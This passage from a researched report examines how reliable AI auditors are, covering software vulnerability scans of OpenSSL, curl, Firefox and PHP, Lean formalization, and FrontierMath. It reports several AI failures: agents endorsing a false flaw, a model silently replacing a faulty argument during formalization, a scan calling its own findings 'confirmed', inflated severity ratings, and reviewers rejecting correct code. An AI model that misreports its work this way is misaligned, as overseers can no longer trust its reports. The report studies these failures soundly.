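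This process rejected about 79% of roughly 171 candidates before anyone reported them to the software's developers. Agarwal calculated that figure afterwards, from searches whose procedure changed along the way. Two later searches used the settled procedure and rejected 25 of 30 candidates, or 83%. Agents sometimes rejected real bugs, as they did with lcms2, so these percentages are not false-alarm rates. Agarwal did not measure how many real bugs the process rejected.

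The agents made their worst mistake on OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet uses. Ten of the more than 80 agents in that search reviewed a supposed vulnerability, and all ten endorsed it. The flaw would have let an attacker decrypt a message by sending altered copies and observing how OpenSSL responded.

The attack depends on padding, the filler added to a message's key before encryption. An altered copy yields a wrong key even when its padding is valid. The message then fails a later integrity check, just as it does when the padding is invalid, so the attacker learns nothing. The reviewers had wrongly assumed that OpenSSL would recover the real key, and behave differently, whenever an altered copy had valid padding.

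Another agent, which had not seen the earlier discussion, compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two with wrong keys returned identical values. They would have differed if the claim were true, so the test disproved it.

The odds calculation from the previous section helps explain why ten endorsements were such weak evidence. Suppose a reviewer endorses 90% of real flaws and 30% of false alarms. One endorsement multiplies the odds of a real flaw by 3, and ten independent endorsements multiply them by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000.

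Now suppose that 5% of false alarms depend on a mistaken assumption that all the reviewers share, and that all of them endorse these. Then unanimous endorsement happens for at least 5% of false alarms, so

$$\frac{P(\text{all endorse} \mid \text{real flaw})}{P(\text{all endorse} \mid \text{false alarm})} \leq \frac{1}{0.05} = 20$$

If one in five candidate findings is real before the review, a unanimous endorsement raises the chance that a given finding is real to at most 83%, no matter how many reviewers are added.

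Running OpenSSL on an altered message can expose a mistake that all the reviewers share, because the program's response does not depend on what they believe. The reviewers' agreement would be much better evidence if each of them had written and run a separate test.

Using different models may reduce shared mistakes. In a search of another program, libfuse, a model from a second company found errors in 3 of 19 proposed repairs that agents from the first company had approved, as well as three bugs they had missed. Yet across all the searches, the final review by a different company's model eliminated only about five candidates. Agarwal cites research in which language models agreed about 60% of the time when both were wrong.

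### What a formal proof guarantees

Mathematicians can avoid relying on reviewers' opinions by formalizing an argument, which means translating it into a language that lets a computer check every step. The most popular of these languages is Lean. Formalization can make it possible to check even a proof that is too long for a person to read.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers certified it within about a day. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, and volunteers used two independent tools to confirm that it proved exactly this statement. Several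 proof-checking programs, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one of them took less than 28 minutes.

The checking programs can contain bugs too. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in Lean's official checker. Lean's developers had to publish two accounts of such bugs in August 2026. One response was a new checker called con-leche, which Claude wrote under close human supervision. Claude also wrote a proof that con-leche cannot accept a contradiction, assuming standard set theory is consistent, and the official checker verified it. People therefore have a reason to trust con-leche that does not depend on trusting Claude.

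Reading a formal statement takes much less skill than writing a formal proof. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) estimates that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check confidently that AI had formalized his research papers correctly.

Writing the formal proof can still be a huge job. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof that grew to 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it used a deep result that Lean's library lacked. But the work is getting faster. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, and by November they could do it in 30 hours.

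All this establishes that the formal statement is true. As the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns, it does not establish that the statement is the one its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a neat example, a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$\text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c, n \text{ with } n \geq 3, \quad a^n + b^n \neq c^n$$

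In Lean, 0 is a natural number, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so this statement is false. Lean will accept it as a statement but will never accept a proof of it.

A mistranslation that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) constructs a text that defines $m$ as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. No such number exists, because every natural number is the sum of itself and 0. But Lean's usual function for finding the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. A careless translation sets $m$ to 0, and Lean then verifies a claim about a number that does not exist.

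They also prove that no program can detect every undefined object of this general kind. This worst-case result does not indicate how often AI mistranslates ordinary papers.

A mathematician who knows Lean can usually compare a short formal statement with the original. The comparison is much harder when Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. The Xena blog discusses a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills tens of thousands of pages. Understanding the formal statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the AI proved it, since a garbled version would probably be false.

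Readers can sometimes find a mismatch without reading the definitions. In October 2026 OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its AI-generated theorems. For about 38 of them, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw Lean code with a paper could easily have assumed so.

### The Navier–Stokes translation dispute

A formal proof can also establish the right theorem while leaving the written proof unchecked. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a faulty argument for the true statement that $p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \geq -1$. The argument factored $p(x)$ as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, but the correct factorization is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. At $x = 0$, the polynomial equals 1, while the argument's product equals −1.

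When asked to write the argument as a Lean proof, ChatGPT replaced the incorrect factors with the correct ones, and Lean accepted the result. An AI auditor that flagged the written factorization would still have been right, because Lean checked only the corrected version.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time when a suitable force acts on the fluid. It published a written paper and a Lean proof. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but Bastounis and colleagues found places where it differs from the paper.

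One of these is an estimate for the solution $\varphi$ of an equation $N\varphi = F$, where $N$ measures the rate of change in a fixed direction. Write $\|F\|_m$ for the largest size reached by $F$ or any of its derivatives up to order $m$. The two versions are:

| Version | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Written paper | $\lVert\varphi\rVert_m \leq C_m \lVert F\rVert_{m+4}$ |
| Lean | $\lVert\varphi\rVert_m \leq K_m \lVert F\rVert_{m+5}$ |

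The Lean version needs control over one more derivative of $F$, so it is weaker and does not imply the paper's version. This does not show an error in the paper, whose argument splits $F$ into waves, each with a frequency $k$. Control over $m+4$ derivatives makes the waves shrink at least as fast as $(1+|k|)^{-(m+4)}$. Solving for $\varphi$ multiplies this bound by $1+|k|$, and taking $m$ derivatives multiplies it by $(1+|k|)^m$, which leaves $(1+|k|)^{-3}$. The sum of these terms is finite in two dimensions, as the estimate requires. The Lean proof needs the extra derivative because it takes a slightly different route.

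Bastounis and colleagues also found a more substantial difference between the paper and the Lean version, in the bound on the fluid's pressure. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between two solutions. The bound in Lean also depends on how quickly that difference varies in space, and its proof uses different inequalities. Bastounis and colleagues say the written proof needs the same review as any other paper because Lean has not checked it, though they do not claim that the proof is wrong.

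Such mismatches arise because the AI revises its translation until Lean accepts it, and Lean cannot compare the translation with the paper. If a written step is faulty or awkward to formalize, the AI can succeed by replacing it. Translating the Lean proof back into English would not solve the problem, because someone would still have to compare the result with the paper.

Francisco Villatoro, a Spanish science blogger, finds the mismatch unsurprising. In *El problema del milenio de Navier–Stokes y la traducción de Lean* (2026), he argues that AI wrote the paper to explain a proof that already existed in Lean, so people should examine the Lean code. He found the paper's ideas convincing but its explanations incomplete in several places. He also worries that a conceptual error in any of the more than 423,500 lines would invalidate the proof. Lean's checker rules out such errors in the proof's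 steps, so people only need to examine the final statement and the definitions behind it.

A mathematician who only needs to know that the theorem is true can rely on the Lean proof, but one who wants to use the four-derivative estimate in another problem has to check the written argument.

AI has already failed in practice at judging whether a translation is faithful. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had used AI to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote a reader who examined one book in which Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements. He could not find one without a fatal error. Mistakes like these could spread if other people build on the code. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues support large-scale formalization but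 warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

### Flaws with no cheap witness

Many flaws cannot be demonstrated by running a program or evaluating one case. The C++ standard is a document, so nobody can run it to see whether a sentence is wrong. Agarwal blames the OpenSSL mistake partly on agents that had been reviewing standards, where they could only reason about the text, and kept doing the same with software they could have tested.

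Agarwal checked suspected defects in the standard in two ways. One was to submit them to its maintainers, who accepted one substantive correction and five editorial ones. The other was to run 587 test programs through several C++ compilers, which translate code into instructions for a computer. If the compilers give different results, at least one of them has a bug or the standard is unclear. Even if the results match, the compilers' developers may all have misread the standard in the same way.

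An unsound study design is harder to settle. Suppose 82 of 100 treated patients recover, compared with 58 of 100 untreated ones, and an AI auditor objects that healthier patients were more likely to choose the treatment. If the researchers recorded how ill each patient was, a checker can split the results:

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 72 of 80 recovered (90%) | 18 of 20 recovered (90%) |
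| Severe illness | 10 of 20 recovered (50%) | 40 of 80 recovered (50%) |
| All patients | 82 of 100 recovered (82%) | 58 of 100 recovered (58%) |

If a treatment's apparent benefit disappears after adjusting for how ill the patients were, anyone can confirm the objection by redoing the calculation. If nobody recorded the severity of the illness, the checker can say only that it might explain the difference. The checker can then look for other data, ask a specialist how likely the problem is, or wait for a trial that assigns the treatment at random. A committee's approval can't make the study sound, though the C++ committee can decide by vote what its standard should say.

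A perfect check of the numbers can still miss misleading framing. A drug that lowers a risk from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 halves it, and a press release that mentions only the halving contains no false figure. Whether the release misleads depends on what readers conclude from it. A checker could show it to some readers, ask how many people in 10,000 the drug would help, and compare their answers with the true figure of one. That would take far more work than checking the arithmetic, and people would still have to agree on how much misunderstanding is too much.

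Bowkis and colleagues gave deciding what a set of experiments implies about an AI model's safety as an example of a task that people misjudge. A checker can recompute every score in a safety report and still not know whether the tests resembled the situations in which people will use the model, or whether the summary makes the results sound more reassuring than they are.

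## Software and cryptography: records of flaws found in real use

Software security has the largest records of AI audits on real work. Many flags come with an input that triggers the flaw, and the people who maintain the program eventually decide whether to change it. Anthropic (2026) keeps one such record, a public dashboard of the vulnerabilities that its Claude models have found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. These were the figures on 2 November 2026:

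| Stage | Findings | What puts a finding in this row |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | A Claude model flagged it |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | An outside security firm examined it |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | The firm judged it real |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | The maintainers received the firm's report |
| Reported without review | 3,225 | Anthropic sent it to the maintainers directly |
| All reported | 5,087 | Either of the two rows above |
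| Acknowledged | 3,635 | The maintainers replied |
| Patched | 629 | The maintainers released a fix |

Some candidates reach maintainers after one of six outside firms has tried to reproduce the flaw, judged whether it is real and how serious it is, and written a report. Anthropic sends others without that check, sometimes because the maintainers have asked for unreviewed findings. These direct reports make up 63% of the total and may contain false alarms, according to the dashboard.

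About 28,000 candidates, three-quarters of the total, had taken neither route. Even of the 6,009 the firms confirmed, fewer than a third had reached a maintainer through the firms. Claude has flagged candidates much faster than people can check them. Anthropic says that human review is the slowest step and that it lacks the capacity to report every bug it knows to be real.

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the findings they received. The other 88% were not necessarily rejected, since patches take a long time to write and release. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable sign of impact than the number of confirmations. A maintainer who patches a flaw has had to understand it and accept some risk of breaking something else.

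### Why 94.2% may not hold for the other candidates

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but these were not a random sample, because Anthropic gives priority to findings that appear critical or highly severe. In Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026), the security company Echo makes the same objection to earlier figures. By 22 May, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of 23,019 candidates and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%. Echo suspected that this rate reflected only the quality of the best candidates.

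The answer makes a big difference to the total, because 31,590 candidates had no outside review in November:

| Share of unreviewed candidates that are real | Real findings in total | Precision across all candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | about 35,800 | 94% |
| 50% | about 21,800 | 57% |
| 20% | about 12,300 | 32% |

Comparing the May and November figures gives a rough test of Echo's suspicion. Between those months, the firms reviewed about 4,500 more findings and confirmed 95.7% of them. If they had used up the good candidates first, they should have confirmed a smaller share of the later ones. The share was slightly larger, which is mildly reassuring. But the models also produced about 15,000 new candidates in that time, so the firms could keep choosing the most promising ones. The November count also includes findings from other Claude models, while the May count covers Mythos Preview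 alone.

The firms could estimate the share of unreviewed candidates that are real flaws to within about five percentage points by reviewing a random sample of 400. They have already reviewed more than ten times that many.

The 94.2% also depends on what counts as real. Anthropic includes bugs that others had already reported, and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix because they affect code that people can't normally reach or involve an attack the project doesn't try to prevent. This is sensible, since the firms give their verdict before the maintainers have seen the report. But it means a finding can be a "true positive" on the dashboard even if the maintainers don't consider it a vulnerability.

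### Schneier's objection about false alarms

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described thousands of vulnerabilities, including the 27-year-old OpenBSD bug and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing program. The security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie replied in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, that the public had seen only "a highlight reel". Anthropic had not disclosed how often the model flagged code that was fine. Schneier and Lie thought this mattered because a model that raises thousands of false alarms still needs skilled people to sort its output, while a precise one might not.

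The dashboard partly answers them. It shows that outside specialists judged thousands of Claude's findings real. It doesn't show the precision of the unfiltered output, which Schneier and Lie asked about, because the firms have seen only a selected sixth of that output. It also has no data on recall.

Schneier and Lie were also unsatisfied with Anthropic's evidence about severity. Anthropic had reported that its security contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings 89% of the time, based on 198 findings. Later evidence suggests that maintainers agree much less often. Help Net Security describes 27 published vulnerabilities for which Mythos Preview's ratings can be compared with those of independent scorers and maintainers:

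| Severity | Mythos Preview | Independent scorers and maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

The model rated 13 of the 27 too high and one too low. For example, it gave the top rating to a flaw in Temporal Server, a program for running long business processes, but the maintainers rated it low because an attacker would already need privileged access. A reader can't easily tell from source code who will have such access in practice. The model was usually right that something was wrong but often mistaken about how much it mattered. If a process reviews the most severe findings first and relies on the model's ratings, people will spend time on the wrong findings.

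They also expect language models to do best on software that resembles their training data, such as popular open-source programs, and worse on medical devices or industrial control systems. The dashboard doesn't address this worry because it covers only open-source projects, so its precision might not carry over to software the models know less well.

### curl and the flood of bad reports

Following one program through many audits helps show what an auditor missed, which totals across 680 projects cannot do. The data-transfer tool curl has the best public record of such audits. It has about 176,000 lines of code and perhaps thirty billion installations. Its developers fix every warning from several conventional code analysers, and automated services constantly feed it unexpected inputs to see whether it fails. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, writes about the results in unusual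 detail.

At first, AI made curl's security work harder. The project had paid for reports of real vulnerabilities since April 2019, and people began sending in AI-written reports that nobody had properly checked. Stenberg tried several remedies, according to the Linux news site LWN. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Public shaming helped a little, and he also banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day.

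The curl project stopped paying for bug reports at the end of January 2026, as daniel.haxx.se's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced. Its stated reason was that rewards gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems (quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*). Someone seeking a reward can write a false report in minutes, but a maintainer may need hours to confirm it is false.

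The project was also receiving useful AI reports at the same time. In one week of December 2025, it received six security reports. Two were obviously worthless and one was a real vulnerability, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for 13 December. AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities that the project was then preparing to publish. The share of all AI bug reports that were valid was therefore a poor guide to the reliability of any particular tool, or to what its user had done to check the output.

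By late May 2026 curl was getting more than one report a day, about double the 2025 rate, and Stenberg considered the quality far higher than ever before. Ending the rewards may have discouraged people from inventing problems, but AI models also improved over those months. It is unclear from curl's experience how much each contributed. Good reports were exhausting too. In posts collected with daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg describes spending almost every working day on them and worrying about the team's health.

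### What the AI tools of 2025 found in curl

In August 2025, curl received its first accurate report that appeared to involve AI, from Google's Big Sleep team. In September, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, found mostly with the AI code analyser ZeroPath. Stenberg reports in *A new breed of analyzers* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025) that the list led to about 50 fixes. He was surprised that any tool could find so much in code that so many other tools had already checked.

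More lists followed, from Rogers and from Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company that sells AI code audits. According to *Daniel's week* (Stenberg, 2025), the developers had worked through 809 possible issues by mid-October and fixed about 15% of them, or some 120. The other 85% were not all false alarms, since many of the rejected items on the first list were small issues that the developers didn't think were worth changing, and some were cases where they disagreed with the tool about how the code should behave.

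Stenberg says the older tools missed these bugs partly because a conventional analyser has to build the program before checking it. People can build curl in too many ways, for different operating systems and with different optional components, for anyone to run the analyser on all of them. The AI tools read the source code directly, including parts that hardly any other analyser had examined.

But the tools also detected problems that older ones could not, such as comments that described the code incorrectly and code that broke the rules of its communication protocol. They found a memory leak that had gone unnoticed for more than a decade, though Stenberg thought it looked easy to spot in hindsight.

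These bugs are mixed evidence that AI has an ability people lack. Many were ordinary slips, such as confusing two variables, and a patient programmer who read the right lines could have found them. But people lacked the patience to read 176,000 lines with every possible configuration in mind. So the bugs are mainly evidence that AI can help with the quantity of work.

### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, one accepted

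In May 2026, someone with access to Mythos Preview used it to scan curl and sent Stenberg the report. It listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", which only the model had confirmed. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the fifth was an ordinary bug.

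The scan also reported about twenty bugs without labelling them as vulnerabilities, and almost none were false alarms. So the model was much more reliable at finding defects than at judging which were security problems or how severe they were.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview had been "primarily marketing", because he saw no sign that it found more or subtler problems than earlier tools. He also acknowledged that the comparison was unfair to Mythos Preview. AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had already led to 200 to 300 fixes, so the easier bugs were gone.

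Curl still had many vulnerabilities, despite the short list. The next release, in June, disclosed 18, a record for a single release according to daniel.haxx.se, and four were of medium severity. The Mythos scan had contributed one. Researchers may have reported some of the others before the scan, so they may not all be misses. But AISLE (2026) found six of the 18, including the oldest security issue anyone has ever reported in curl, which the scan very probably missed.

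AISLE attributes the record to the attention Stenberg's article about the scan attracted. If so, the number of vulnerabilities found in June depended heavily on how many people were looking for them.

### Three empty lists in August

A cleaner, unplanned test came on 24 August 2026, when Stenberg wrote publicly that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that Codex Security's list was empty. ZeroPath, a third AI auditor, had nothing either. People had been checking the program for almost thirty years.

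AISLE then ran its own system on the code and had sent 29 reports by the next day. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that six of the findings became CVEs, entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, all of low severity. AISLE describes one of the other 23 as a false alarm and the rest as valid minor bugs.

AISLE has an interest in this result because it sells audits and argues that the system built around a model matters more than the model itself. It also chose which comparison to publicise. But the result is more trustworthy than most vendors' comparisons, because Stenberg had announced the empty lists before anyone knew what AISLE would find, and curl's maintainers decided which findings deserved a CVE.

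This result is strong evidence that clean reports are unreliable, but much weaker evidence about which tool is best. The other three tools had already found most of what they could, and the developers had fixed those flaws, so any new auditor that worked somewhat differently would have had an advantage. The absence of further reports from AISLE was no more reliable. After the August scan, Stenberg asked the company for a full audit, which found 18 more vulnerabilities in time for the October release. AISLE had improved its system by then, but it's hard to believe that curl's developers had introduced all 18 in a few weeks.

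### The high-severity flaw that every scan had missed

On 14 October 2026 the curl project released a fix for a high-severity vulnerability. The project had published only two others of that severity since 2021, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). A malicious server could take control of a computer that was uploading a file to it, though Stenberg considers the conditions for this very hard to meet. A crash was much more likely.

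The flaw had been in every release since February 2025, as The Hacker News' *curl Patches HTTP/2 Upload Flaw After PoC Demonstrates Client-Side Code Execution* (2026) notes. It was therefore in the code through all of these audits:

| Date | Audit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September and October 2025 | ZeroPath and AISLE | 809 possible issues |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview | Five claimed vulnerabilities and about twenty bugs |
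| By 24 August 2026 | Mythos Preview, Codex Security and ZeroPath | Nothing more to report |
| Late August 2026 | AISLE | 29 reports |

Luna Tong of Anthropic found a vulnerability in curl using the company's new OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects for such flaws, and reported it on 15 September. *A UAF turned RCE* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how curl's team confirmed the flaw within hours and cut two weeks from the release schedule to deliver the fix sooner.

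An Anthropic tool found the most serious flaw three weeks after Anthropic's model stopped finding any. It's unclear why, because Anthropic has not stated which model the scanner uses, and Tong may have guided the search or given it more attempts. Counting this flaw and AISLE's six, at least seven vulnerabilities remained when the model's lists came back empty on 24 August.

The October release fixed 24 vulnerabilities. AISLE had found 18 of them, Tong had found one, and others had found the remaining five. Capture-recapture reasoning suggests that when searches find mostly different flaws, many more remain.

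The severity of missed flaws also matters for oversight, because a supervisor approving a system can often tolerate a few minor defects but not a disastrous one. In the year before September 2026, AI auditors helped remove hundreds of bugs from curl, but the most dangerous vulnerability stayed in the program the whole time.

### Forty-five reports in one email

At the end of October, one of curl's maintainers enrolled the project in OSS Scanner. On 5 November, an automated email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low severity. Most came with a way to reproduce the problem, and many with a proposed fix. The maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and judged that three were not bugs (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*).

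The last report flagged correct code in curl and proposed a change that would have created the vulnerability it described. A maintainer who trusted the scanner because its other reports were good would have been the most likely to accept the change without checking it.

curl's experience gives two different precision figures for each scan, depending on whether a flag has to identify a vulnerability or only some real problem:

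| Scan | Reports | Accepted as vulnerabilities | Real problems of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, May | 5 | 1 (20%) | 2 (40%) |
| AISLE, August | 29 | 6 (21%) | 28 (97%) |
| OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 (11%) | 41 (91%) |

The 91% is close to the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard. If the outside firms count defects as generously as in the last column, maintainers might accept far fewer of the confirmed findings as vulnerabilities than the dashboard suggests. One project isn't enough to establish this, and curl is unusual. It is so well tested that its remaining flaws tend to be minor, and the project had recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability, so some of the 36 ordinary bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

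That change in standard shows that people partly decide what counts as a confirmed catch. Whether a crash is a security problem depends on who could cause it and what they would gain. Stenberg found that many of the reported problems were theoretical, meaning no user had ever run into them. A maintainer with limited time might reasonably ignore them, but an attacker looking for unusual cases would not.

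Checking the reports took considerable work even though they were good. Stenberg spread their publication over several days to spare the team. He complained that AI reports are always far too long, however simple the problem, and that the proposed fixes usually needed human work before use. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed two weeks later. He may take curl out of the programme if later batches are equally trivial. Under the rule from OpenAI's code reviewer, a correct flag can still not be worth the work of checking it.

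### Firefox and PHP

AI auditors have found more in programs that have had less of this treatment or are much larger. Version 150 of Mozilla's Firefox browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla's developers had to judge each flaw worth repairing, which makes this much better evidence than a list of candidates. The same model found only one accepted vulnerability in curl, so one program's results are a poor guide to another's. The number of fixes doesn't measure the model's precision or recall.

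Schneier and Lie mention that Mythos Preview turned vulnerabilities in Firefox into 181 usable attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous best model. This figure has little bearing on whether the model would notice a flaw, because the test measured how well it could exploit flaws it was given. Help Net Security explains that the test used 50 known flaws, with five attempts at each, and that the model succeeded in 181 of the 250 attempts. Anthropic had also removed some of the browser's normal protections.

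The PHP flaws of October 2026 mattered more to the public because an estimated 70% of websites use the programming language. On 21 October, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Word of the flaws had leaked early. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*, organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily restricted access to their sites for fear that attackers would act before everyone had installed the fixes. Five days later, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK knew of no mass attacks.

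These were serious flaws in software that a huge number of people depend on, so AI auditors can find more than the trivia that the curl case alone might suggest. The PHP case also shows why a confirmed catch can be urgent in a way that it never is in mathematics. Once a flaw is known, every unpatched copy of the program is in more danger, and maintainers have little time to decide whether to believe the report.

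### AI reviewers that reject correct code

All of these records start from flags that someone thought worth reporting, so they contain very little about how an AI reviewer treats correct code. Jin and Chen studied this directly in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (March 2026). They gave language models a description of a programming task and a program, and asked whether the program met the requirements. The programs came from standard exercise collections that include tests, so the researchers knew which were correct.

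The models often misjudged correct programs as defective or as failing to meet the requirements, which Jin and Chen call overcorrection. Asking the models to explain their verdict and propose a repair led them to reject more correct programs, possibly because a request for a repair implies that something needs repairing. Fort suspected a similar effect when cheaper models flagged the repaired FreeBSD function.

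AI reviewers can be this unreliable in the study even though outside firms confirm 94.2% of Anthropic's findings, because the two results measure different things. The firms see candidates that a model has already picked out from an enormous amount of code, and security flaws often come with a test that demonstrates them. A reviewer deciding whether a program does what a paragraph of English asks for may have no such test to run. The study also appeared before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and newer models may overcorrect less.

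As a remedy, Jin and Chen propose running both the rejected program and the model's repaired version on the same tests. If the original passes, the model's objection was probably mistaken. This method could also have exposed the backwards report about curl, if somebody had a test for the vulnerability that the proposed change would have introduced.

Overcorrection can be a serious problem for oversight if developers use the reviewer's verdicts to train another AI system. That system may learn to satisfy mistaken complaints and produce code that is longer or more defensive than necessary, and sometimes worse.

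### Cryptographic weaknesses that outsiders cannot examine

A curl user can read each of the 45 reports and the maintainers' reasons for accepting or rejecting it. Readers have far less to check in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before the public. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods.

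The companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. They also report that the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards, which are designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers.

Withholding the methods is easy to justify, since publishing them could help attackers while the affected algorithms are still in use. But it prevents outside mathematicians from checking the result. They have no argument to examine or formalize and no program to run, so they have to judge the claim by who supports it and how those people have acted.

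That indirect evidence is fairly good. Two competitors announced the result together after separate discoveries, and both moved up their own switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027. Companies would be unlikely to rush such a change over a result they doubted. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged the country's most sensitive networks to speed up the same switch. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use.

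These endorsements are not entirely independent, because the US had briefed the British agency, which could have picked up any mistake American experts made in assessing the work. This is less of a problem than it was with the ten AI agents that endorsed a false OpenSSL vulnerability, since the agencies employ specialists who can examine the mathematics and have strong reasons to be careful. Still, an outsider can't tell whether both teams checked the result or one accepted the other's assessment.

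People can sometimes prove a cryptographic discovery without revealing how they made it. For example, someone who claims to be able to read coded messages can decode one that a sceptic has written. But this works only if the attack is practical. A weakness may greatly reduce the work of breaking a code and still leave far more than any existing computer could do. According to a Financial Times report relayed by Bloomingbit in *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048*, the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard that online finance relies on.

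A company could also publish a digital fingerprint of its unpublished work, as Anthropic already does for software vulnerabilities in a ledger of 7,349 entries. A fingerprint reveals nothing about the flaw, but when the details come out, anyone can check that they match what the company recorded earlier. This would prevent a company from quietly replacing a failed claim with a better one, but it would not help anyone judge today whether the claim is true.

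The organisations that have to respond don't need to settle that question first. Governments were already recommending the newer standards before the announcement because of the threat from quantum computers. An organisation can adopt them without knowing which older algorithm is weak, and it would lose little by switching early even if the AI-found weaknesses turned out to be less serious than the companies believe.

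## Mathematics: mistakes found in published papers and expert-written problems

Mathematics has no maintainer who must accept or reject reports of errors in published theorems, as Stenberg does with bug reports for curl. Castillo-Ramirez observes that journals rarely publish corrections, so many mistakes are known only by word of mouth among specialists. The value of an AI-found error as evidence therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly people chose to check it afterwards. In one case, people reviewed a whole set of problems before changing any scores, while other projects have reported thousands of errors with little sign of human checking.

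### The FrontierMath audit

The most thoroughly checked case is FrontierMath, a collection of hard problems that the research group Epoch AI uses to measure how well AI models do mathematics. More than 60 mathematicians helped create it, and a typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. Each problem has a definite answer, often a very large number, and a program checks the model's answer against it.

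In the original quality control for *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity. Epoch then arranged second reviews of a random sample, which found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Epoch's published estimate for the whole set was 7% (Epoch AI, *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, 2025). That figure covered fatal ambiguities in the problem statement and faults in the answer key or the checking program. In October 2025, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems.

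The share that eventually needed changing was six times the estimate. On 11 May 2026 a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid, but it promised a thorough human review before releasing new scores. Version 2 came out a month later, on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists the changes. (Tier 4 is the hardest group of problems.)

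| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

These totals don't show what fraction of the AI's flags were correct. A third of 350 is about 117, and Epoch eventually changed or removed 147 problems, so at least about 30 were found after the first announcement, and more if some of the 117 were false alarms. Epoch accepted that all 147 were faulty, though expert reviewers had passed them.

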